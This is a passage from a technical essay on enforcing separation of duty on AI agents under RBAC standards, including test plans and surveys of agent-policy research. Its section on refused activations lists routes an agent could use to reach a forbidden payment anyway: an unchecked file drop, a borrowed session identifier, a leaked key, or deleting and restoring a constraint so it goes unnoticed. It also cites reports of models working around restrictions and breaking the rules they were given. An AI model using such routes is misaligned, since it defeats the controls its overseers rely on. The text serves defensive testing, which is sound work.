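Some systems let a user hold several roles but activate only one per session. Annex B.1 of the standard excludes them, because core RBAC requires that users be able to exercise several roles at once. Li and colleagues wanted the standard to accept such systems and cited Security-Enhanced Linux and the Informix database as examples.

They argue partly that a single-role system has safer defaults, because an oversight leaves a user with too little access rather than too much. An administrator who wants Dana to use two roles together has to create a new role that combines them. In a system with several active roles, she can combine any role she receives with those she already has, unless somebody remembers to forbid it.

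Single-role systems are also easier to review. An auditor of the payables office would check four sets of permissions, one for each role. If a session could have several active roles, there would be 15 possible combinations. An SSD constraint of n = 3 on all four roles and the DSD constraint on Invoice Clerk and Payment Approver would reduce them to nine, but the auditor would have to work out which nine are allowed. With ten roles and no constraints, there would be 1,023 combinations.

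Ferraiolo, Kuhn and Sandhu had left out single-role systems after considerable debate. They argued that administrators would create large roles covering whole jobs, or users would have to log on and off many times while working. They also warned that users might end up with a separate account for each role, which would cause problems for separation of duty and accountability. If several roles can be active at once, administrators can define a small role for each task, and users can activate only the ones they need.

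The objection about large roles partly concerns systems that restrict a user to membership of one role, which Li and colleagues were not proposing. They had also anticipated it, arguing that too much power is easier to notice in one role than when it is spread over several memberships. The objection about multiple accounts is more serious, because a system that doesn't link Dana's two accounts will count their roles separately.

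Logging on and off costs an agent much less than it costs a person, because the surrounding software can switch roles in milliseconds. One active role per session is therefore probably a sensible default for agents. An office with no role hierarchy can get the same effect from a conforming product with one DSD constraint that covers every role:

CreateDsdSet(One at a Time, ROLES, 2)

The administrator must then add each new role to the constraint with AddDsdRoleMember. If the administrator forgets one, a session could activate it alongside any other role, so this version loses the safe default that made the design attractive.

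Temporary cloud credentials can resemble single-role sessions. On Amazon Web Services, a program calls AssumeRole with the name of one role and receives credentials that work for that role until they expire. But, as with other access tokens, an agent can request a second role while the first credentials still work, which gives it two sessions with one role each.

To prevent this, the office has to limit which credentials an agent can hold at the same time. For example, separate software could request credentials for the agent and withhold the Payment Approver ones until the Invoice Clerk ones have expired. This works only if the agent can't call AssumeRole itself.

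### Apache Fortress

Apache Fortress is an open-source Java library that implements the standard's functions under nearly the same names.

The administrator creates the constraint on Invoice Clerk and Payment Approver with createDsdSet. According to Apache's *Create a Dynamic Separation of Duty (DSD) Set*, the call requires a name, while the member roles and n are optional, and n defaults to 2. Because members are optional, the administrator should confirm that both roles are in the set. Apache's *Create a Static Separation of Duty (SSD) Set* describes the same parameters and default for createSsdSet.

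Suppose Dana's session has Invoice Clerk active, and the software running her agent calls addActiveRole to add Payment Approver. Apache's *Add Active Role* lists six conditions for the call, including that the new role must not violate DSD. If it does, Fortress throws a SecurityException, an error the calling program has to handle. Apache's *Fortress Exception Handling* lists this error as code 2055, ACTV_FAILED_DSD.

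The code matters because activation can also fail for other reasons. Code 2053, for instance, means the session has timed out, and the software can reasonably respond by opening a new one. After code 2055, it should stop and report the conflict instead of dropping Invoice Clerk and trying again.

The other function that should test DSD is createSession, which logs the user in and activates roles in one call. Apache's *CreateSession* mentions an exception for violations of security policy but doesn't name DSD, so a buyer should request a session with both roles and check whether the system refuses it. Apache's *Constant Field Values*, a list of the library's settings and codes, includes a configuration property for the DSD validator. This suggests that the check depends on how the office configures the library, so a test on the supplier's installation is not enough.

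Two features of createSession need care when an agent is involved:

- If the caller sets the isTrusted parameter to true, Fortress doesn't require a password. The option exists for single sign-on, where another system has already identified the user. An agent that could use it might open a session in Omar's name.
- The call returns a Session object that contains the active roles, and addActiveRole takes that object as input. The gateway should keep the object, so that the agent can't alter it or request roles directly.

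DSD can't strictly control a multi-step approval process by itself, because Dana can activate one role after the other. Apache's *What ANSI RBAC is* nevertheless suggests DSD for this purpose.

### What other standards leave out or add

Some products advertise support for XACML, an OASIS language for writing access policies. Version 2.0 of its RBAC profile covers core and hierarchical RBAC but neither static nor dynamic separation of duty, which it leaves to a possible future profile. ORBIT's *OASIS RBAC*, a page of design notes from a research network, quotes the reason: the profile assumes that a user's roles are already enabled when a request arrives.

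An XACML product built to that profile can therefore perform the CheckAccess function, but something else has to decide which roles a user may hold and activate. Support for the profile is not evidence that a product performs either separation check.

INCITS 459, ANSI's *Requirements for the Implementation and Interoperability of Role Based Access Control* (2011), requires an audit and reporting function, which INCITS 359 does not. An office that uses agents needs this function anyway to reconstruct who did what. INCITS 459 also sets out how two systems can exchange roles, users and permissions while they are not in operation, which would help an office replace one product with another. According to INCITS 459, products may implement a component only partially, which is a good reason to ask suppliers about individual functions.

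According to ANSI's scope statement, INCITS 494, the RBAC Policy-Enhanced standard, covers external conditions as well as static constraints between two permissions or between a permission and a role. A product that supports these static constraints could prevent any role from having both the permission to enter invoices and the permission to release payments. That would close the gap that GrantPermission leaves in INCITS 359.

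The GlobalSpec catalogue lists both INCITS 494 and the 2012 edition of INCITS 359 as inactive, but INCITS reaffirmed that edition of 359 in 2022. A buyer should therefore check with INCITS before writing either standard into a contract.

### Two systems built for agents

The Microsoft system that Malik and colleagues describe is the closer of the two to RBAC. It checks each request at five levels: the platform, the tool, the function within the tool, the values passed to that function, and the circumstances. Roles can inherit from other roles, and a team can define a role that spans several tools.

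The published policies have settings for inheritance and for permitted or forbidden values, but none for mutually exclusive roles, so a team could apparently define one role that allows both entering invoices and releasing payments. The system does require several parties to approve the riskiest changes to production systems, and agents can't start that approval process. A similar rule for large payments might protect the office better than DSD, as long as the approvers read each request before approving it.

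*AgentBound* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) restricts Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers, the programs through which an agent reaches its tools. Each server gets a manifest, modelled on Android app permissions, that lists the files, network addresses and secrets it may use. A separate engine runs the server within those limits, with an average overhead of 0.6 milliseconds. The researchers generated manifests automatically and sent 96 of them to the servers' developers. Those who replied confirmed that 80.9% were correct without changes.

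AgentBound's manifests belong to servers and don't assign roles to users, so there are no roles to make mutually exclusive. If one server both enters invoices and releases payments through the same ledger address, limiting network addresses can't separate those duties. The office could use a separate server for each duty, but an agent connected to both servers could still use one after the other. Bühler and colleagues acknowledge that access control can't prevent attacks that stay within the permissions it grants.

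Suppliers may also use "separation of duties" to mean that one agent prepares a transaction and another validates it. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) cites such guidance from Microsoft, but warns that separation turns into self-approval if agents can approve one another. A buyer should ask who controls both agents and whether the product enforces the division or merely allows it. In *L3M*, an agent can give rights to agents it starts but never to itself. This rule applies everywhere, but dividing work between a builder and a runner is optional.

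Neither Microsoft's system nor AgentBound can replace the standard's checks. The payables office could enforce SSD with a central identity system and DSD with a gateway that uses Fortress or an equivalent. It would still have to add the count by controlling person and the history of who handled each invoice.

| System | Static check | Dynamic check |
|---|---|---|
| midPoint | Yes, through role exclusions | No, because users work in other systems |
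| Role Control Center | Yes | No, unless the systems it manages provide one |
| Single-role systems | Only with a separate rule | Built in, for each session |
| Apache Fortress | Yes | Yes, at activation |
| XACML 2.0 RBAC profile | No | No |
| Microsoft's agent system | None described | None described |
| AgentBound | No | No |

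## Testing whether the activation check limits what the agent does

Suppose the office has installed a product that enforces both checks. Dana again holds Invoice Clerk and Payment Approver, and the Enter and Pay constraint prevents both roles from being active together. Her agent is working as an Invoice Clerk in session s1. When it requests Payment Approver, the system refuses.

The agent may still be able to make a payment after the activation check refuses it a role. AddActiveRole controls which roles are active in the session, but payments go through a payment tool, and only CheckAccess connects the active roles to that tool. The ANSI standard doesn't require the tool to call CheckAccess or enforce its result.

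### Four conditions for a binding refusal

A refused activation stops the payment only if all of these conditions hold:

- Every tool call that can move money passes CheckAccess, with the identifier of the session the agent is actually working in.
- The agent has no credential that works outside the session.
- The agent can't change assignments, roles, permissions or constraints.
- No third role carries either of the conflicting permissions.

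Each condition can fail while the other three hold. Suppose the accounting software has an old import folder that was never connected to CheckAccess, and at 17:00 the bank collects any payment file saved there. The agent saves its reports on the same disk, so it can put a payment file in the folder without activating any role. The session identifier can also be wrong. If the agent supplies it, the agent can give the identifier of Omar's open session, where Payment Approver is active. CheckAccess will then work correctly but check Omar's session instead of the agent's.

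Suppose a developer left the bank's access key in a settings file on the agent's machine. The office's payment tool would refuse the payment, but the agent can log in to the bank directly with that key.

The agent might instead have administrative rights, perhaps because someone wanted it to set up its own sub-agents. It could then delete the Enter and Pay constraint, activate Payment Approver, release the payment, drop the role and create the constraint again. An administrator who later lists the constraints will find nothing wrong.

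The last failure requires only the Holiday Cover role, which can release payments. If Dana still has that role from the summer, her agent can activate it alongside Invoice Clerk, because the constraint doesn't include it.

An agent doesn't have to be malicious to use one of these routes. Anthropic reported in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) that its models mostly worked around a restriction instead of stopping.

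Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026) rely on similar conditions in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*. Their system, FORGE, is a reference monitor, a component outside the model that allows or blocks each action before it takes effect. Its guarantee assumes that it intercepts every relevant action, that the facts it receives are accurate, and that no permitted action can alter the policy or the monitor.

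Checking every call is probably the hardest condition to meet, because an agent that can run programs can act in ways that nobody listed as tools. *ActPlane* (2026) describes a check inside the operating system, which can also cover what those programs do. In a test with 190 recorded agent runs, this check detected 77.2% of violations, while three checks on individual tool calls detected 34% to 40%. A language model judged the outcomes, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the gap is large.

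### Ten tests

The office can test the conditions on a copy of its system, using $1 payments to an account it owns. A script should make the calls from the agent's machine, under the agent's login. Asking the agent to attempt a forbidden payment is a poor substitute, because if the model declines, the office still doesn't know whether the payment system would have blocked the payment.

Each refusal also needs a matching call that should succeed. Otherwise, a payment tool that is simply broken would pass most of the tests.

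| Test | Setup | Call | Expected answer | What a wrong answer reveals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Stray permissions | The current roles | RoleOperationsOnObject(r, invoices) and RoleOperationsOnObject(r, payments), for every role r | Only Invoice Clerk returns "enter", and only Payment Approver returns "release" | Another role carries one of the duties |
| 2. Refused activation | Dana's session s1 has Invoice Clerk active | AddActiveRole(Dana, s1, Payment Approver) | Refused | The constraint is missing, or the product doesn't test it |
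| 3. Payment after the refusal | The same session | Release a payment in s1 through each payment tool | Refused, and the bank receives nothing | A tool skips CheckAccess or ignores its answer |
| 4. Borrowed session | Omar's session s2 has Payment Approver active | Release a payment from Dana's agent, giving s2 as the session | Refused | The tool accepts any identifier the agent supplies |
| 5. No session | All sessions are closed | Try every route from the agent's machine to the bank, including saved tokens and scheduled jobs | No payment | The agent has a credential outside the session |
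| 6. Administrative rights | The agent's login | AssignUser, GrantPermission, AddInheritance and DeleteDsdSet | All refused | The agent can change the rules that restrict it |
| 7. Removed role | A session of Dana's has had Payment Approver active since yesterday | DeassignUser(Dana, Payment Approver), then release a payment in that session | Payment refused | Open sessions keep removed roles |
| 8. Parallel sub-agents | Dana has two open sessions with no active roles | Activate Invoice Clerk in one and Payment Approver in the other at the same moment, 200 times | Exactly one succeeds each time | The count covers one session at a time, or it has no lock |
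| 9. Borrowed authority | The agent may release payments for Omar, and Priya is only an Invoice Clerk | Release a payment with Priya as the requester | Refused | Anyone can use the agent's authority |
| 10. Both duties on one invoice | The agent has entered a test invoice for Dana | Switch her session to Payment Approver and release the payment, then try again in Omar's session | The switch succeeds, but both releases fail | The payment system has no history rule, or applies it only to people |

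Test 1 comes before test 3 because it rules out one explanation for a payment in test 3. Such a payment normally means that a tool skipped the check, but it could also mean that Invoice Clerk has gained permission to release payments. RoleOperationsOnObject is optional in the standard, so the office may have to export the permission assignments (PA) and search them instead. In a product with a role hierarchy, RoleOperationsOnObject includes inherited permissions, so test 1 would also find the Payables Manager role that let Ruth get around the constraint.

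If both activations succeed all 200 times in test 8, the product is counting roles in each session separately. If both succeed only three or four times, it is probably counting correctly but without a lock. The tester should then repeat the test with a sub-agent that has its own entry in USERS, because a count by user will miss that sub-agent.

Test 7 takes a role away from Dana, so the tester has to restore it before going on. To check whether a long run can delay a new constraint, the tester can then delete the Enter and Pay set, open a session with both roles active, and call CreateDsdSet. A product that follows the standard will refuse the call.

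A product that conforms to the standard's DSD component is guaranteed to pass only test 2. It can fail all the others, because they depend on how the office assigned permissions and connected its tools, or on rules that the standard leaves open or omits. The office should therefore run all the tests itself, and repeat them whenever the agent gets a new tool.

### One test in the logs

For test 3, the tester needs three logs: one from the access control system, one from the payment tool and one from the bank. After a successful refusal, they might contain these lines:

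```
access  10:02:11.040  AddActiveRole  user=Dana session=s1 role="Payment Approver"  refused
tool    10:02:11.310  release        payment=T17 amount=1.00 session=s1
access  10:02:11.312  CheckAccess    session=s1 operation=release object=payments  false
tool    10:02:11.313  release        payment=T17  denied
```

The bank's log is empty, as it should be. The tester then tries a second payment tool:

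```
access  10:04:30.115  AddActiveRole  user=Dana session=s1 role="Payment Approver"  refused
tool    10:04:30.420  release        payment=T18 amount=1.00 session=s1
bank    10:04:30.955  accepted       payment=T18 amount=1.00
```

The second tool made the payment without calling CheckAccess. An auditor who read only the access log would see a refused activation and nothing after it, as if the agent had given up. The failure is visible only because the bank accepted the payment.

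A CheckAccess line in the failed test would have pointed to a different fault. If the line showed s2 and returned true, the tool used the wrong session. If it showed s1 and returned false, the tool ignored the result. If it showed s1 and returned true, Invoice Clerk has a permission it shouldn't, and test 1 missed it.

### What agents can complete alone

The tests cover one pair of duties in one office. *AuthorityLens* examines a similar question for whole products, namely which parties must take part before a given outcome can happen. The parties may be the agent, the person who approves its requests, or a second model that reviews them. The researchers listed 599 outcomes, such as deleting a file outside the working folder, and found the smallest group that could cause each one. They covered 13 configurations of three coding agents (OpenAI's Codex, Google's Gemini CLI and the open-source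 OpenCode). The table gives six results.

| Configuration | Outcomes possible, out of 599 | Agent alone | Another party needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, asking for approval | 597 | 318 | 279 |
| Codex, full access | 599 | 599 | 0 |
| OpenCode, Build or Plan | 537 | 537 | 0 |
| Gemini CLI, default | 552 | 79 | 473 |
| Gemini CLI, default with model review | 552 | 11 | 541 |
| Gemini CLI, "Yolo" | 552 | 545 | 7 |

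Switching Codex to full access adds only two possible outcomes, but the agent also no longer needs anyone else to reach the other 279. The switch therefore removes all separation of duty, and comparing only the outcomes possible under each setting would barely show this.

OpenCode's Plan setting resembles a role constraint with a gap. It blocks the main agent from using the ordinary file editor but not the command line, so the agent can still bring about the same 537 outcomes by itself. Gemini CLI's Plan setting also removes the command line, which reduces the possible outcomes to 76. Likewise, refusing a role in the payables office achieves little if the import folder still works.

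Sub-agents added no separation. In Codex, each sub-agent could do alone whatever the main agent could do alone. In OpenCode, even the sub-agent meant for exploring code could bring about all 537 outcomes. The researchers call this replication of authority and distinguish it from separation, which requires an added party to take part.

These figures describe what the parties could do, not how often they do it. If the researchers missed a route, an agent may be able to do more alone than the table shows. The count also includes a reviewer as a full party however carelessly it approves requests, and the paper notes that people accept most permission prompts. The 473 outcomes that need a person's approval in Gemini CLI's default setting may therefore get much less scrutiny than readers might assume.

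### Instructing the model or checking its calls

Recent studies suggest that instructions such as "never pay an invoice you entered" help, but not reliably, so the office still needs these tests.

In *Prompts Don't Protect*, Uppala (2026) directly compared instructions with enforcement, using three models and 200 tasks designed to tempt them into using tools outside their job. In one task, a data-analysis agent got a message from someone claiming to be the chief financial officer, who wanted an urgent $5,000 refund. With no guidance, the models chose a forbidden tool in 48.5% to 68.5% of tasks. When the instructions listed the permitted tools and prohibited all others, the range was 4.0% to 37.0%. The rate fell to zero when a proxy between the models and the tools removed forbidden tools from the list and checked each call again.

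The zero rate follows from the design, since a model can't choose a tool that isn't on its list. The other rates may be higher than current agents would show, because two of the three models were small and older, the third was Claude Haiku 4.5, and the test forced each model to choose a tool.

Uppala separately measured the effect on 140 legitimate requests, this time letting the models decline. The proxy never denied an authorised call. Compared with instructions alone, task success rose from 77.9% to 82.1% for one model, fell from 60.7% to 48.6% for another, and barely changed for Claude Haiku 4.5. Uppala attributes these differences to the shorter list of tools. The proxy's median processing time was about 1.5 milliseconds.

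A newer model also broke rules it had been given. *AgentPolicyForge* (Shang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 5 on 535 requests that invited a violation and 535 legitimate ones. Without the policy, the model made a forbidden call on 98.5% of the requests that invited one. With the policy in its instructions, it did so on 14.77% and refused 8.79% of the legitimate requests. A separate guard model, trained on such policies, reduced forbidden calls to 8.22% and refusals of legitimate requests to 7.48%.

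The guard did better on both measures but still missed about one violation in twelve. Moving the decision from the agent to another model isn't enough. An untrained guard, GPT-6-luna, let through 16.64% of the violations and blocked 15.14% of the legitimate requests, worse than the instructed agent on both measures. Shang and colleagues built their guard for policies that exist only as text, and say that an office with complete executable rules can use those directly.

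Instructions can also increase violations. In *SOCpilot* (2026), which tested models that plan responses to security incidents, the same policy text lowered the share of GPT's runs with violations from 54% to 47% but raised Claude's from 36% to 87%. Checking the finished plan against the rules was a more stable control than the policy text.

Sometimes the agent lacks the facts it needs to follow a rule. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) reports that adding general rules to the instructions cut violations from 286 to 122 in 300 risky cases, although the agents still couldn't see the details needed to apply them. An agent told not to pay invoices Dana entered can't follow that instruction if the invoice record doesn't show who entered it, but the payment system can look that up.

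*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) applies fixed rules to the name and arguments of each tool call. A language model writes the rules for each task and may narrow them as the work proceeds, but it needs approval to widen them. The success rate of attacks hidden in the agent's data fell from 39.9% to 1.0% on the AgentDojo benchmark and from 70.3% to 3.9% on the ASB benchmark. On ASB, defences that only added instructions had little effect. The agents completed about as many legitimate tasks as before.

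These results came from a pessimistic setup in which the approver accepted every request to widen the rules. Only 6% of rule changes on AgentDojo needed approval, so a person could review them, and human review brought the attack rate to zero. The main tests used GPT-4o, an old model. Attacks on Claude Sonnet 4 succeeded only 6.8% of the time without Progent and 0.5% with it, so a better model leaves fewer attacks for the rules to prevent.

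An office can install Progent as a proxy without changing the agent, but the proxy doesn't check calls to tools built into the agent, which is the same weakness as the payables office's unchecked folder. Checking those calls requires adding a few lines of code to the agent.

AgentBound confines tool servers to listed files and network addresses. When Bühler and colleagues tested it against a set of malicious servers, it blocked all nine attacks that tried to reach something outside the permitted boundary but none that stayed inside. One attack it missed told the agent to redirect cryptocurrency transfers to a different address through a service it was allowed to use. In the payables office, the equivalent would be a Payment Approver sending a real payment to the wrong account. AgentBound delayed server startup by only a few tenths of a second.

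### Too early, or a useful cap

Surapani and colleagues argue that activation checks come too early to govern what an agent does. When the system lets Dana's agent become a Payment Approver, nobody yet knows which supplier it will pay, how much, or why. They propose a decision at every tool call. They would also have the system consider what prompted the action, since an email from a supplier shouldn't be able to trigger a payment just because the agent that read it has the right role.

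Every violation in the tests by Shang and colleagues used a permitted tool, for example to transfer more than the limit or open someone else's record. A check based only on which tools a role may use would have allowed them all. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* (2026) reports that carefully written attacks made agents misuse their privileges in an average of 79% of cases with one agent design and 91% with another.

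The opposite view is that an early check usefully limits the damage any later mistake can cause. If an attacker takes over Dana's agent through a hidden instruction while only the Invoice Clerk role is active, and the four conditions hold, the agent can't release any money, even if the office didn't foresee the attack and doesn't know it happened.

Checks on individual calls can't offer that, because somebody has to anticipate each rule. Muruaga's gateway showed how much a single missing rule can matter. Checking each call separately can also miss a harmful total. An agent that releases 300 payments of $400 may pass a $500 limit every time and still send $120,000 to the wrong place. Surapani and colleagues count limits on such combined effects among the main unsolved problems.

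But the cap lasts only until the next role change, so it is useful only if a person or the surrounding software decides when the agent changes roles. Many offices will probably overlook this, since letting the agent switch roles itself is more convenient and still satisfies DSD.

The "too early" verdict is right about harm that one role can do alone. No activation check will stop a Payment Approver from paying the wrong account, so the payment system has to examine the amount, the account and the invoice's history each time. Palumbo and colleagues give a rule of this kind:

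Deny(a) :- ProtectedAPICall(a), not HasApproval(a)

The rule blocks a protected action unless it has the required approval. For payments, the office could define HasApproval as approval by someone other than the person who entered the invoice. The rule would then block Dana's theft even after she switched roles.

The activation check is still worth keeping as a guard against harm that requires two roles, even in an office that has such a rule. If someone writes the rule badly or forgets to apply it to a new payment tool, an agent confined to Invoice Clerk still can't pay anyone, provided the tool calls CheckAccess.
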